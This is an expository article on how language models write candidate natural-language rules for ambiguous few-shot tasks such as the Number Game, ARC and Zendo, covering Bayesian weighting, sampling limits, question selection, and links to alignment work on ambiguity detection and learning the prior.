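# Language models proposing natural-language hypotheses for an ambiguous task or concept

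## What it means for a language model to propose hypotheses

Examples and short instructions usually fit more than one rule, so the learner has to work out which rule the teacher meant. In one family of methods, a language model makes these guesses explicit by writing candidate rules in ordinary words. A second step checks the candidates against the examples, and the system acts on the rules that pass. These methods descend from program synthesis and the psychology of concept learning. They are also relevant to AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their operators intend), where one problem is how a machine could notice that its instructions are ambiguous.

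The Number Game, a task from cognitive psychology, shows on a small scale how many hypotheses can fit a few examples. The learner sees some members of an unknown set of whole numbers between 1 and 100 and must judge which other numbers belong. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) lists some concepts that the single example 16 could stand for, including square numbers, powers of two, even numbers and numbers ending in 6, but also "odds but also 16" and "97 and 16". There are 2^99 sets of numbers in that range that contain 16 (about 6 × 10^29), and 2^96 of them would still fit after three more examples.

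People narrow this down quickly. In Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, eight people played the game. After seeing only 16, they gave most test numbers fairly similar ratings. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it wasn't. The examples don't imply that rule, since they also fit "even numbers" and "all powers of two, except 32 or 4". The players also relied on their own sense of which rules a person is likely to have in mind.

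A hypothesis is a candidate rule, written in words or as a program, and it is consistent if it agrees with every example so far. The intended concept is the rule the person who set the task had in mind. A task is ambiguous when consistent hypotheses give different answers for some new case. The hypothesis space contains all the hypotheses a method could in principle consider. Tenenbaum built his hypothesis space for this game by hand from 5,083 sets. Almost all were intervals, such as "numbers between 16 and 23", and the rest were based on mathematical properties, such as being prime or a multiple of a small number. He acknowledged that the space included only a fraction of the hypotheses people might think of.

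Realizability is the assumption that the hypothesis space contains the intended concept. In Tenenbaum's space, it holds if the person meant powers of two but not if the person meant "97 and 16". More examples do not fix this, because examples can only remove hypotheses. Once the learner has seen both 16 and 97, the only sets left are intervals that start at 16 or lower and end at 97 or higher, all of which wrongly include 50.

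### The procedure in outline

In the newer methods, a language model acts as the proposer, supplying the candidate hypotheses. The experimenter gives it the examples and a description of the task, then samples many answers. Ellis adapted the cover story that human players had read, added the example numbers, and had Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, complete the description of the hidden concept up to a hundred times. In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 64 descriptions for each visual puzzle in a set.

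A computer cannot run a sentence such as "numbers ending in 6", so a model next translates each description into something checkable, usually a short Python program. In the Number Game, the program runs on every number from 1 to 100 and returns those in the set. Ellis did not consider the program essential; a second neural network could instead judge how well a description fits an example, which would allow looser comparisons.

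The filter then compares each program's output with the examples. Wang and colleagues looked for a program that reproduced every example. If none did, they returned the errors to GPT-4 for another attempt, and after a fixed number of rounds they kept the program that got the most examples right. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, also revised hypotheses in rounds. In their illustration, "select the smallest item" fits the first two lists a learner sees but fails on the last, while "select the first item" fits them all. Ellis used a softer filter that weights each hypothesis by its prior plausibility and by how probable it makes the examples.

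The system can apply the surviving hypotheses to new inputs, including held-out examples, which experimenters keep back to test the chosen rule. Where the hypotheses disagree, it can instead ask the person a question. The three 2023 papers are about the first use, prediction.

A model can also be asked for the answer directly, without stating hypotheses. For comparison, Ellis gave GPT-4 the example numbers and a test number, and measured the probability that it would respond "yes". All three papers report that stating hypotheses did better on most of their tests. A direct answer also comes without a rule that anyone can check. The network may be following one internally, but nobody can run it on the examples to see whether it fits, or tell whether the network applied the same rule to the next input. Qiu and colleagues point out that even a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model followed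 the underlying rule. A written list of hypotheses also shows a person what remains uncertain. If the list contains "squares" and "powers of two", someone can say which is meant, whereas a probability of one half that 36 belongs doesn't show what the uncertainty is about.

### From hand-built languages to large language models

Program induction means inferring a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Before language models were used for this, a designer typically wrote a small formal language, and an algorithm searched it for programs that fit the examples. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) modelled human category learning as Bayesian inference over a language of logical rules. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) described a language for editing text in spreadsheets,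 with restricted regular expressions (patterns that match text), conditionals and loops. Its algorithm found a program in a fraction of a second and could handle ambiguity by ranking the programs when several fit. *DreamCoder* (2020) presented a system that adds abstractions shared by many solutions to its own language as it solves tasks, and trains a neural network to guide the search.

Someone still had to choose the starting vocabulary. Ellis compared his method with a program-induction system that had 28 primitives. The same researcher had selected those primitives and created the dataset of shape concepts. Ellis then made up two new concepts, "shapes with the majority color" and "shapes with the least common color". Sixteen human participants learned them within a few rounds. The program-induction system could not learn either one, however long it searched, because its primitives could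 not express them. This is a failure of realizability, even though each concept can be stated in five or six words of English.

Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, proposed learning new concepts by searching over natural-language descriptions, and wrote that they knew of no earlier work that treated a general learning problem this way. They trained two networks on tasks that came with descriptions. An interpretation model estimated the probability that a description matched an image, and a proposal model generated descriptions from example images. To learn a new concept without a description, the system sampled ten descriptions from the proposal model, kept the one that the interpretation model scored highest on the examples, and used it to judge a new image. A typical concept was "a blue shape near a yellow triangle", which the system had to infer from four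 images. It judged 70% of test images correctly, compared with 64% for the best alternatives and 50% for guessing. On a text-editing task, accuracy on the validation problems rose from 66% with one sampled description to 80% with a hundred.

In the image experiment, the descriptions rarely matched the true concept, even when the predictions were right. Sometimes a description only had to mention a circle, because the circle alone was enough to decide the case being tested. A correct prediction is therefore fairly weak evidence that a system has found the intended concept.

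The proposal model of Andreas and colleagues was a small network that learned from a few thousand tasks, and the captions in the image experiment used a vocabulary of only 30 words. The 2023 papers replaced it with large pretrained models, which needed no annotated tasks and could draw on a far wider range of concepts. Together, English and Python can express the majority-colour rule and nearly any other rule in these experiments, so realizability in the strict sense became much easier to satisfy. But a system examines only the few dozen or few hundred sentences that the proposer writes, so in practice realizability now requires the correct rule to be on that list.

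### The alignment problem behind it

Alignment researchers had reached the same requirement from a different starting point. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) set out eight research problems on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. The first, inductive ambiguity identification, is how to train a system to detect and report cases that its training data leave largely undetermined. They illustrated it with an old story in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in the photographs are in sunshine and all the American ones are under cloud, so the network learns to detect brightness. The story may well be a fable, but they add a first-hand report from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory once had a classifier that identified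 bugs by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides. Taylor and colleagues wanted a learner that would detect that its training data showed no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about such cases.

Choosing what to ask a user is harder than it sounds. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes a hypothetical system that has learned to identify photographs of tanks by their brightness. It queries its user in the standard way, by presenting cases near the boundary. The baffled user labels pictures at intermediate light levels "not tanks", and the system ends up with a more exact brightness threshold. A human looking at the same photographs would have noticed several ideas that the labels might point to and asked, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" A language model acting as a proposer also writes down several different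 ideas in words, which is the main reason to think the two lines of work belong together. Taylor and colleagues also remarked that humans may need more transparent hypothesis spaces to interact efficiently with such a learner.

The agenda's clearest formal model is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) explains as a game. The learner has a set of hypotheses H, which is assumed to contain the true one. For each new input, the learner either gives an answer or outputs ⊥, meaning "ambiguous", in which case it sees a label. It loses if an answer is off by more than a tolerance ε, and it has to avoid losing without using ⊥ too often. The strategy is to keep every hypothesis that has done well so far, answer when they agree to within ε, and output ⊥ otherwise. This works with high probability if H is a small finite set or a low-dimensional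 linear class.

A language model's list of a few dozen proposals is a small finite set, which suits this part of the theory, but the list may violate the realizability assumption by omitting the correct hypothesis. Disagreement among the proposals reveals only the ambiguity that they cover. Suppose a model sees 16 and proposes squares, powers of two and even numbers, and the next number is 64. All three hypotheses include 64, so the learner says yes without asking. If the person meant numbers ending in 6, that answer is wrong, and the learner has given no sign of doubt.

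Weaker assumptions help only partly. Taylor and colleagues cite a version of KWIK learning that tolerates some failures of realizability, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses. MIRI suggested requiring only a "grain of truth", meaning that the learner's prior Q must give every hypothesis f at least a fixed fraction of its probability under the true prior P, so that Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for some constant k. A concept f that the proposer never writes has zero weight in the candidate list, so the list fails this test too whenever P(f) is above zero.

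A commenter on the Arbital entry doubted that inference was the hard part, because a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about two competing classifications. The open question would then be whether the system is motivated to ask. The reply was that a system that uses induction to learn what a "user" is, or what one wants, cannot assume it has already solved that problem each time it faces a basic induction. Pretrained language models make the commenter's premise more believable, since they start out with a lot of information about what people say and mean. But we still have to measure whether the hypotheses they list include the right alternative.

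### Five ways to miss the intended concept

Between the person's intention and the system's final choice, the intended concept can get lost at five points.

1. Words cannot express it. Ellis limited his claims to abstract symbolic concepts such as "prime numbers less than 30" and left aside those that rest on perception or movement, such as "dog" or "chewing". People recognise dogs reliably without having a description that would let a stranger do the same.

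2. The proposer never writes it. Words would do, but no sample contains them. Wang and colleagues tested 100 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. Human annotators found a correct description among GPT-4's 64 attempts for only 49 of them.

3. The translation garbles it. For one ARC puzzle a human had written a correct description that mentioned a "color pattern" on the left side of the grid. GPT-4 wrote a program that treated the first three columns as the pattern, and it failed. GPT-4's own description of the same puzzle mentioned a 3x3 coloured square, and that one produced a working program. Of the 49 puzzles with a correct description, 33 led to a correct program.

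4. The filter wrongly rejects it. If an example contains a mistake, a strict filter throws out the very rule that the task's author had in mind; Wang and colleagues came across three text-editing tasks with faulty examples. Economies can have the same effect. To save on testing they had GPT-4 condense its 64 hypotheses into 8, and the correct one sometimes disappeared in the process.

5. The method prefers a rival. The intended concept survives the filter along with others, and the system picks a correct-unintended rule, one that fits the examples shown but is not what the author meant. How often this happens depends heavily on the examples. In the ARC experiments Wang and colleagues saw only one task where a program fitted all the training examples and then failed the test. A lone 16 in the Number Game leaves more than 1,300 of Tenenbaum's 5,083 sets standing, and checking them against the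 example again will not separate them.

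## The mathematics of proposing and filtering

Rules that all fit a lone 16 can still differ in weight. Ellis took the weights from Bayes' rule, treating each English sentence as a hypothesis. With h for a hypothesis and x₁ to xₙ for the examples,

p(h | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ p(h) × p(x₁ | h) × … × p(xₙ | h).

The left-hand side is the posterior, the plausibility of h after the learner sees the examples. On the right, p(h) is the prior, its plausibility before the learner sees them, and the other factors are the likelihoods, which give the probability of each example if h is true. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so to get probabilities, the learner divides the right-hand side by its sum over all hypotheses.

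For the prior, Ellis used a small open language model to score each hypothesis, which gives natural-sounding English a higher prior probability, and also tried a prior fitted to human judgments. The likelihood depends on which numbers the hypothesis covers. To predict whether a new number belongs, the model adds up the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses that cover it.

In principle, that vote runs over every possible sentence, which no computer can manage. Ellis therefore drew tens to hundreds of sentences from the proposer and took the vote among those alone. The proposer is a proposal distribution q(h | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability that the language model writes sentence h given the examples. Ellis notes that the approximation is good if the proposed sentences account for much of the posterior mass, which is the total probability spread over all possible sentences given the examples.

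### Exact weights and Ellis's substitute

Suppose the proposer writes "even numbers" in 60 of 100 samples and "powers of two" in 3. Giving each sample an equal vote would treat the proposer's habits as if they were evidence. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique from the 1950s, corrects for this by dividing by q:

weight of h = prior × likelihood / q(h | x₁, …, xₙ).

If the proposer writes one sentence twenty times as often as another with the same prior × likelihood, each copy gets a twentieth of the weight, so the proposer's preference cancels out on average. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (Elvira and Martino, 2021) gives the method's requirements. The user must be able to compute both prior × likelihood and q, the proposer's probability of writing the hypothesis, for each sample. Also, q must be above zero wherever the posterior matters for the answer, because weighting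 can't recover a hypothesis that never appears in the sample.

The probability q of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4 did not expose those probabilities, so Ellis removed duplicates from the samples and weighted each distinct sentence by prior × likelihood, without dividing by q. The result is the exact posterior restricted to the sentences on the list. How often the proposer wrote a sentence no longer affects its weight, but paraphrases still count separately. "Powers of two" and "numbers of the form 2^n" are different sentences for the same set, so a concept that the proposer phrases in five ways can get five entries.

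Zhang, Lian and Li (2026) handle the same obstacle differently in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*. They treat the language model as a black box, so they can sample from its prior but cannot score a given sentence under it. They weight each sampled rule by its likelihood alone. The model's tendency to write some rules more often than others serves as an implicit prior, whereas Ellis's prior is a separate component that a designer can inspect and adjust.

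One of their experiments shows why votes need weights. The hidden rule labelled a sequence of four integers by whether its digit sum was even. The best of five independent runs always reached 100% on the test sequences, but an unweighted majority vote over the five got 67.2% right because the wrong rules outvoted the correct one. Their weighted method reached 100% in all three repetitions. It also revised its hypotheses along the way and took about three times as long to run, so the weights may not account for all of the improvement.

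### The Number Game with numbers filled in

Ellis assumed that each example is a random draw from the concept, apart from a small probability ε that it is a random number from 1 to 100. If we ignore noise (ε = 0), each member of a concept with |h| members has probability 1/|h|, and every other number has probability zero. Four examples that all belong to the concept therefore have likelihood (1/|h|)⁴. The table gives the likelihoods for six hypotheses, where "powers of two" starts at 2.

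| Hypothesis | Members from 1 to 100 | Likelihood of 16 | Likelihood of 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1/50 | 1/6,250,000 |
| Square numbers | 10 | 1/10 | 0 |
| Numbers ending in 6 | 10 | 1/10 | 0 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1/6 | 1/1,296 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1/5 | 1/625 |
| 2, 8, 16 and 64 only | 4 | 1/4 | 1/256 |

After 16 alone, "powers of two" is favored over "even numbers" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. After all four examples the ratio is (50/6)⁴, about 4,800 to 1, before accounting for priors. A filter that only checks consistency could not separate the two rules, because both fit all the examples. The ratio comes from the size effect, since four numbers drawn at random from the fifty even numbers would rarely all be powers of two.

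The last two rows show that the likelihood is not enough on its own. "Powers of two except 32" is ahead of "powers of two" by (6/5)⁴, about 2 to 1, and the bare list of the examples is ahead by about 5 to 1. A rule that covers exactly the examples always has the highest likelihood. Only the prior can count against such rules, so the choice of prior matters a good deal. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of the model, in which the prior for number concepts shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each extra word. "Powers of two except 32" is two words longer than "powers of two", so its prior is lower by a factor of 7.4. Combined with the likelihoods in the table, this puts "powers of two" ahead by about 3.6 to 1. A learner with only these two candidates would give 32 a 78% chance of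 belonging to the concept.

The size effect also assumes that the examples are random members of the concept. This assumption doesn't hold in Ellis's experiments with coloured shapes, where the learner sees which shapes belong and which don't, and the likelihood is the probability of those labels. Every consistent rule predicts the labels equally well, so only the prior ranks the rules. The assumption also fails when a helpful teacher picks informative examples. Ellis notes that modelling this would require the teacher and the learner to reason about each other's beliefs.

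### When the intended concept is not on the list

Now suppose the person did mean "powers of two except 32", but the proposer never wrote it. Its weight is zero, whatever its prior. If the surviving hypotheses are "powers of two" and "even numbers", both contain 32, so the vote on 32 is wrongly 100% yes. Restoring the noise barely changes this. With ε = 0.01, "square numbers" would also survive and count against 32, but its weight would be about a ten-millionth of that of "powers of two".

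The strength of a unanimous vote as evidence depends on m, the listed hypotheses' share of the full posterior. If every listed hypothesis includes some number, the probability that the number belongs to the concept is at least m, because the unlisted hypotheses add between 0 and 1 − m. More generally, if hypotheses holding a fraction v of the listed weight include the number, the probability lies between mv and mv + (1 − m). A unanimous vote is therefore strong evidence at m = 0.95, but guarantees a probability of only 30% at m = 0.3. In the example with the word-count prior, leaving out the exception rule lowers m to at most 0.78.

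The learner cannot determine m from its own weights, because it rescales them to sum to 1 whether the list holds nearly all of the posterior or very little of it. Agreement among the hypotheses that remain after filtering is therefore evidence only if there is a separate reason to believe that the proposals are broad.

The usual diagnostics don't provide that reason. The most common one, the effective sample size, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It ranges from 1, when one sample has all the weight, to the number of samples, when they share it equally. Ten equally weighted hypotheses have an effective sample size of 10 whether or not an eleventh is missing. Elvira and Martino warn that a low value is a symptom of malfunction, but a high value doesn't imply that the sampler works well.

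Zhang and colleagues use disagreement among the hypotheses to signal uncertainty, and it was a reasonable signal in their tests. On the three tasks where their weighted method was always right, its hypotheses agreed on every test case. An unweighted variant, which averaged 90.6% on the digit-sum task, had 29, 30 and 3 disputed cases out of 60 in its three repetitions. But they attribute those disputes to the pool containing both correct and incorrect rules, so the tests provide little evidence about how reliable unanimity is when the correct rule is absent.

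### How many samples a rare hypothesis needs

If the proposer writes a particular hypothesis with probability p on each draw, it fails to write it with probability 1 − p. Over N independent draws it misses every time with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of seeing the hypothesis at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why a model can keep giving correct hypotheses and still omit most of the hypotheses consistent with the data. Setting the chance to 95% and solving for N gives N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. The table applies the formulas to the 64 samples Wang and colleagues drew per puzzle and the up to 100 samples Ellis drew for the Number Game.

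| Probability per draw | Chance of appearing in 64 draws | Chance in 100 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 47% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 29,956 |

For small p, the last column is roughly 3/p. At the budgets people have used, a hypothesis that the model proposes one time in a hundred has about an even chance of appearing, and one that it proposes one time in a thousand will usually be missing.

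Exact importance weights wouldn't solve this problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting about exp(D) samples are necessary and sufficient. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the target, which is the average of the logarithm of (target probability / proposal probability) over hypotheses drawn from the target. If the posterior puts all its probability on one hypothesis and the proposer writes that hypothesis with probability p, then D = ln(1/p) and exp(D) = 1/p, the same order of magnitude as in the table. They also warn against using the variance of the sampled values to judge whether an estimate has converged. In this setting, that variance would be computed from the same draws that missed the hypothesis.

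The formula extends from one hypothesis to the whole list. Adding 1 − (1 − p(h))^N over all the consistent hypotheses gives the expected number of distinct ones in N draws. Suppose K favourites hold a combined probability a. Each favourite adds at most 1 to the sum, so together they add at most K. Any other hypothesis adds at most N × p(h), because the chance of hitting it at least once in N tries can't exceed N times the chance of hitting it in one. The probabilities of these others sum to 1 − a. The expected number of distinct hypotheses is therefore at most

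K + N(1 − a).

With K = 5, a = 0.99 and N = 100, the bound is 5 + 1 = 6 distinct hypotheses. If 200 hypotheses fit the examples, 100 draws will find at most about 3% of them on average, and each further 100 draws will add at most one more. All the draws may still pass the filter, because the favourites also fit the examples, so a high pass rate does not show that the model has proposed a wide range of hypotheses. Chen and colleagues report that the models they tested do concentrate on a few favourites.

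In the board game Zendo, a player works out a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured blocks by building arrangements and learning whether each one obeys the rule. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write candidate rules and tested the result on eight new arrangements. When the model wrote all its hypotheses afresh from the accumulated examples, the average score was 6.16 out of 8 with 15 hypotheses per round and 6.18 with 150. This is what one would expect if the model strongly favours a few hypotheses, although the lack of improvement could have other causes.

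The formulas assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, and real systems can depart from both assumptions. The Zendo prompts asked for 15 rules at a time, so the model wrote later rules with the earlier ones in its context and could avoid repeating them. Chen and colleagues point out more generally that a generator that avoided its earlier outputs could cover the set efficiently. For existing models, they recommend changing the distribution rather than just drawing more samples from it.

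### What English can express and what a model will write

The concept "powers of two except 32" can be stated in five English words, but whether it reaches the list depends on q, which varies with the model, the prompt and the sampling settings.

A language model normally gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, so almost any sentence could come out eventually. But a sentence with a probability of one in a million will be absent from any list that someone is willing to pay for. Many systems also sample only from the most likely tokens, or always take the single most likely one, which gives many sentences a probability of exactly zero. The chance of such a hypothesis appearing at least once in N samples, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is zero for every N, so more sampling doesn't help.

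The prompt can have a similar effect. Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues told the model not to propose "negative rules" such as "there is no green block", because they found that this improved performance and made the system's behaviour more like people's. One of their ten hidden rules was "nothing is upright", which is only three words long in English. Their instruction excluded that wording, though the model could still propose a positive rewording. Narrowing the proposals this way may well improve results on average, but it makes them worse for people whose intended concept is of the excluded kind.

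Prompts and sampling settings can only bring out ideas that the model already has. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot learn what pretrained models do not already understand.

### Revising a small pool as examples arrive

A system can change the distribution it draws sentences from as it learns, instead of drawing more from the same one. Sequential Monte Carlo methods do this by keeping a small pool of weighted hypotheses, called particles, and updating it after each new example. The Zendo system repeats the following cycle.

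1. The language model writes an initial pool of simple rules from the first example.
2. When a new example comes in, the program scores every rule in the pool on all the examples so far. It keeps the best ones and asks the language model to revise the worst in light of the new example.
3. The program draws a new pool from the old rules and the revisions, and weights each member.
4. It resamples, which means that it copies rules with high weight and drops rules with low weight. Then it waits for the next example.

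In one run, the pool contained "There must be a blue block". Then an arrangement in which a blue block touched a green one turned out to break the hidden rule, and the model revised the sentence to "there must be a blue block touching a red block". This was a small edit to a rule that had done well until then, whereas a proposer that starts afresh each round would have to produce the longer rule all at once.

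A theorem guarantees that if the old pool gives correct averages over the old posterior in expectation (up to a constant), the new weighted pool does the same for the new posterior. As in importance sampling, the proof divides by the probability of proposing each rule. Because GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities are hidden, the system collects the old rules and the revisions in a finite list and draws from it uniformly, which gives each listed rule the same known probability. The other proposal term in the formula is also uniform. Both terms cancel when the system normalises the weights, leaving prior × likelihood, the same weight that Ellis used. The theorem also requires a nonzero proposal probability for every sentence with any posterior weight, but a uniform draw from a short list gives zero probability to every sentence outside it. The weights can therefore be correct relative to each other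 for the listed rules, but they still can't account for rules outside the list.

The method's advantage must then come mostly from better proposals. On Zendo it scored 6.55 out of 8, against 6.18 for a method that wrote its hypotheses from all the examples at once and refined the best of them. In a second game, about which objects set off a machine, it solved 7 of 20 tasks perfectly, while the comparison method solved 3. The differences are modest and the samples small, but both results favor the method. Zhang and colleagues raise the sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's output is) for hypotheses that score below the median. This encourages changes of structure, such as a switch from a linear rule to a piecewise one, and should broaden the range of proposals.

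A small pool of hypotheses makes the order of the examples matter, whereas in Bayes' rule the likelihoods multiply to the same product in any order. People are also affected by order. When they see 30, 31 and 33 first, they settle on something like "numbers around 30" and tend to keep it even after 24, 21, 36 and 39 suggest multiples of three. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three and disregard the 31. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a pool of 70 particles. This supports the method as a model of people, but it is a drawback for a system that has to find out what someone meant, because once the right rule has dropped out of the pool, it returns only if the proposer happens to write it again.

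### Choosing the next question

A learner that can ask questions should prefer those whose answers would change its beliefs the most. The standard measure is expected information gain. For a possible query x with possible answers y, it is

the average over y of D( p(h | data, x, y) ‖ p(h | data) ),

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here from the current posterior to the posterior after the answer, and the average weights each answer by how probable the learner thinks it is. When the answer is yes or no and each hypothesis predicts it with certainty, the formula reduces to something simpler. If v is the share of the weight that predicts yes, the gain in bits is

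−v log₂ v − (1 − v) log₂(1 − v).

This is highest, at 1 bit, when the vote splits evenly, and it is zero when the vote is unanimous.

If a learner starts with equal priors on four hypotheses and has seen only 16, the likelihoods in the first table give "powers of two" 43% of the weight, "square numbers" and "numbers ending in 6" 26% each, and "even numbers" 5%. Asking about 32 splits the weight 48 to 52, for a gain of almost exactly 1 bit. Asking about 64 gains 0.82 bits, because only "numbers ending in 6" excludes it. Asking about 10 gains 0.29 bits, and 7 gains nothing because all four hypotheses exclude it.

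In Zendo, a query is a new arrangement of blocks, and there are too many to score them all. Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues had the language model suggest arrangements that would support or falsify the current hypotheses, then computed the expected gain of each suggestion over the current pool and used the best. This gave the score of 6.55. The score fell to 5.84 with arrangements generated at random, and to 4.72 when they showed the model the hypotheses and asked it for a good experiment. The source of the candidates made little difference, since a hand-written random generator also reached 6.55 with ten candidates to choose from. The benefit came from scoring the candidates against the hypotheses, which is a fairly strong practical argument for having explicit hypotheses.

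But the calculation covers only hypotheses in the pool, so it can assign zero expected gain to a query that would reveal a missing one. After the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, if the pool contains only "powers of two" and "even numbers", both hypotheses include 32, so the expected gain from asking about 32 is zero and the learner will never ask. If "powers of two except 32" replaced "even numbers" in the pool, the expected gain from the same question would be about 0.76 bits under the word-count prior. A random query could reveal the missing rule, but random queries did worse overall in Zendo, so omissions of this kind were apparently not the main source of error there.

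The problem does not arise when every possibility can be listed in advance, because the list then includes the correct one. In a shopping task, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues treated each product in the shop's catalogue as a hypothesis, updated the probabilities exactly, and chose questions by expected information gain. Their assistant asked more informative questions than a language model with ordinary prompting and was more likely to find the product the customer wanted.

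## Arguments over whether words can capture what a person means

Nobody can list every concept a person might have in mind, so a learner needs some reason to propose certain concepts and ignore others. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that examples cannot supply that reason.

### Grue and the history of words

Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds not examined before t.

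An obvious reply is that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time. Goodman answered that this depends on which words a speaker starts with. The word "bleen" applies to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem artificial to them for the same reason.

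Priors that count words have the same weakness. With the word-count prior of Piriyakulkij and colleagues, "powers of two" led "powers of two except 32" by about 3.6 to 1 only because the exception adds two words. If English had a single word, "trowers", for the powers of two except 32, that hypothesis would be two words shorter than "powers of two" and would lead by about 15 to 1 on the same examples.

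Goodman's own solution was to look at how people have used the words. They have often projected "green", extending it from cases they had examined to cases they hadn't, while almost nobody has projected "grue". Goodman called predicates with a long record of projection entrenched, and held that when two equally supported hypotheses conflict, we should choose the one with the better entrenched predicate. He allowed new words, since they can inherit entrenchment from related older ones.

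This is a fairly good argument for a proposer that has learned from human text, because the text contains much of that record. Piriyakulkij and colleagues similarly write that pretraining on human language gives these models certain human priors. The argument may even work better here than it did for Goodman. He wanted to know which predictions about emeralds are justified, and it is hard to see why emeralds should conform to human habits of speech. But what a person means by a few examples does depend on human habits, so a record of those habits is direct evidence of what the person means.

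A language model learns from every mention of a word, whereas Goodman's entrenchment counts only the word's use in predictions. Philosophers have written "grue" many times without expecting any emerald to turn out blue. Entrenchment also reflects a whole community's usage, but the intended concept is one person's, and that person may really mean "powers of two except 32". Goodman used entrenchment to choose between hypotheses he had already stated. When a language model proposes the hypotheses, the same preference for entrenched words affects which ones it writes at all.

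### The case for language

Ellis describes natural language as "a vast reservoir of human concepts" that also provides a flexible way to combine them. For example, someone who didn't know the words "bachelor" and "valedictorian" could still build the concepts from more common ones, as "an unmarried man" and "the student with the highest grades in a school." The second concept involves comparing the student with every other student in the school.

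Free combination creates a problem that Ellis, borrowing from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, calls "the curse of a compositional mind". The number of possible combinations explodes, and most of them are useless. A pretrained language model reduces the problem because it has learned which combinations people tend to make. Ellis treats English as a workable substitute for an inner language of thought, whose basic concepts nobody has managed to list. He doesn't claim that people think in English, and he acknowledges strong evidence that people can think without using the brain's language regions.

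He argues this only for abstract symbolic concepts, not for ones like "dog". Piriyakulkij and colleagues likewise assume that clear English can define every hypothesis, though they note that "chair" and "dog walking" are notoriously hard to define. They still think symbolic hypotheses best explain how people learn from a little data, but they doubt that their model explains fast inferences that people can't put into words.

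A natural-sounding sentence can state an unlikely hypothesis. When Ellis used a small language model's scores as the prior for his shape concepts, the scores depended heavily on syntax and did not reflect meaning. He had to fit the prior to human judgments before it worked well on those concepts.

### Learning the prior

Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed getting judgments of plausibility from people and building the learning procedure around them. He starts with a dataset D of labeled inputs and a new set D* whose labels are unknown. The usual approach is to fit a neural network to D and run it on D*. Many networks fit D, and training may pick the one with the smallest weights or the one it finds most easily. Christiano calls this preference an implicit and "somewhat strange" prior. It is far from what a person would believe after studying the same data.

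If D were small, a person could simply study it and then label D*. But D may contain billions of examples. Christiano therefore suggests searching for a text z that states the lessons of D and maximises

log Prior(z) + the sum of log P(y | x, z) over all pairs (x, y) in D.

Prior(z) is how probable people find z before seeing the data, and P(y | x, z) is the probability they give to label y for input x if they assume z is true. The best z maximizes the logarithm of prior × likelihood, so it is the hypothesis with the highest posterior by human standards. Christiano also wants z to be able to express uncertainty, for instance by stating that a quantity lies between 2 and 3.

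The procedure has four steps:

1. People judge the plausibility of some candidate texts, and label some inputs on the assumption that a given text is true.
2. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, so that a computer can score many texts on all of D.
3. People take the winning text and use it to label a random sample of D*.
4. Another network learns to imitate those labels and handles the rest of D*.

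Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. Every husky in D is on snow, while some of those in D* are on grass. One candidate text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. Another tells the labeller to answer "husky" if the bottom half of the image has a lot of white pixels. Both predict the labels in D equally well, and a network's own prior may not favour the description of the dog. People find that description much more sensible, even if they have never heard of huskies. The snow rule is a practical analogue of "grue", since it agrees with the intended rule on all of D but not on all of D*.

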